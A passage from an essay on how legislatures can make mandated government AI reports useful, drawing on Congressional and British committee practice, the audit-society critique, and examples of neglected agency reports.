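Technical expertise matters most when the report's author has an interest in the result. Cliff Stearns, the former congressman whose staff threw reports away, told the Post that members relied on think tanks to monitor agencies for them. Congress sometimes takes a better approach and requires the GAO to review an agency's report and send lawmakers its findings, in one case within 180 days. A state legislature could ask its own auditor or analysts to do the same with the AI report. A committee would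 then need only enough expertise to understand the review and ask good questions about it.

Committees need the power to call witnesses because they cannot put follow-up questions to a written report. California lawmakers learned at their August hearing, months before the first annual report was due, that the Office of Emergency Services did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable. But the power is limited when the companies are foreign. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018, and MPs could not compel him while he stayed abroad. Four developers did send representatives in October 2026, probably because refusing would have looked bad when the public was so concerned.

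A duty to respond is the clearest difference between the two British cases. It gives MPs a date for comparing the experts' recommendations with what ministers agreed to do. Without such a duty, a request can go unanswered for years. When Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah reminded him that a predecessor of her own committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky AI system. Narayan mentioned legal conditions on automated decisions but didn't name a regulator. A written response due by a set date would have made it easier to see that the question was still unanswered. The Business Committee now plans to keep its own record of recommendations and commitments, and to return to unanswered questions.

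Time for a special debate may be the least important condition. Politicians cited the climate experts in debates on energy and flood defences as well as carbon targets. Members can likewise use an AI report when Parliament debates policing, hospitals or the benefits system, provided they have read it.

These two British cases differ in subject and politics, so they can't show how much each condition contributes. New York could be a better test. Its report will name two committees but require no response. After a few years, lawmakers could add a duty to respond and see whether anything changed.

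### Do reports become a ritual?

Sceptics think that even a well-designed report becomes a routine that protects the government more than it informs anyone. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that constant checking can become a "ritual of verification", in which organisations learn to produce documents that satisfy inspectors without changing how they work. In *Playing with Words While Yemen Burns* (2017), the arms-trade scholar Anna Stavrianakis similarly argued that British ministers used their claims of strict, careful licensing to manage criticism while arms sales to Saudi Arabia continued.

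Legislators can have their own reasons to prefer a report that is only a formality. Jim Manley, a former Senate aide, told the Post that senators sometimes let a colleague order a report to avoid a long debate. Lawmakers who could not agree on AI safety rules could similarly settle for requiring an annual report.

The usual reply is that a duty to report changes what agencies record, even if few people read the result. The dog and cat fur report offers some support for this. To write it, customs officials had to collect figures from more than 320 ports of entry. They recorded 109 searches of commercial shipments in 2012, none of which found illegal fur. Without the report, they might never have counted the searches. Allen Gina, a former customs official, said that staff checked the text closely because nothing was more embarrassing than a public question about a report they had not properly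 reviewed. Similarly, an AI agency that has to report the delay between each incident and its discovery must ask developers for both dates.

That effect depends on officials believing that somebody might ask about the report. In the 1990s David Rust, an official at the Agriculture Department, wrote a careful report on how his agency served the public and heard nothing back. The next year he sent no report, and again nobody contacted him. The Forest Service stopped writing a report on Alaskan timber when the employee responsible left, and missed two years before a senator's staff asked about it. The sceptics are therefore right about reports that nobody follows up, though their critics are also right that officials can act differently when they expect questions.

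Congress already accepts that its committees should follow up on reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Guide to Committee Activity Reports* quotes a 1946 law that told each standing committee to "study all pertinent reports" from the agencies it oversees, but nobody enforced this requirement. Withholding money is a stronger measure. Congress once barred the Army from spending more than half of the money for upgrading a type of armoured vehicle until the Army had explained its plans. Federal News Network reports that lawmakers regularly propose withholding part of the Pentagon's budget over late reports, some up to five years overdue. That lawmakers keep making these threats suggests that threats alone don't work very well, and cutting the budget of a small AI office could leave it even less able to write its report.

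Steps that take less work may do more. A committee could publicly record the day the AI report arrived, send the agency written questions within 30 days and publish the answers. It could also ask every year about one figure from the previous report, so that officials know someone has kept it. Rust would probably have written a second report if anyone had done this with his first. All of this would take a few days of staff time.
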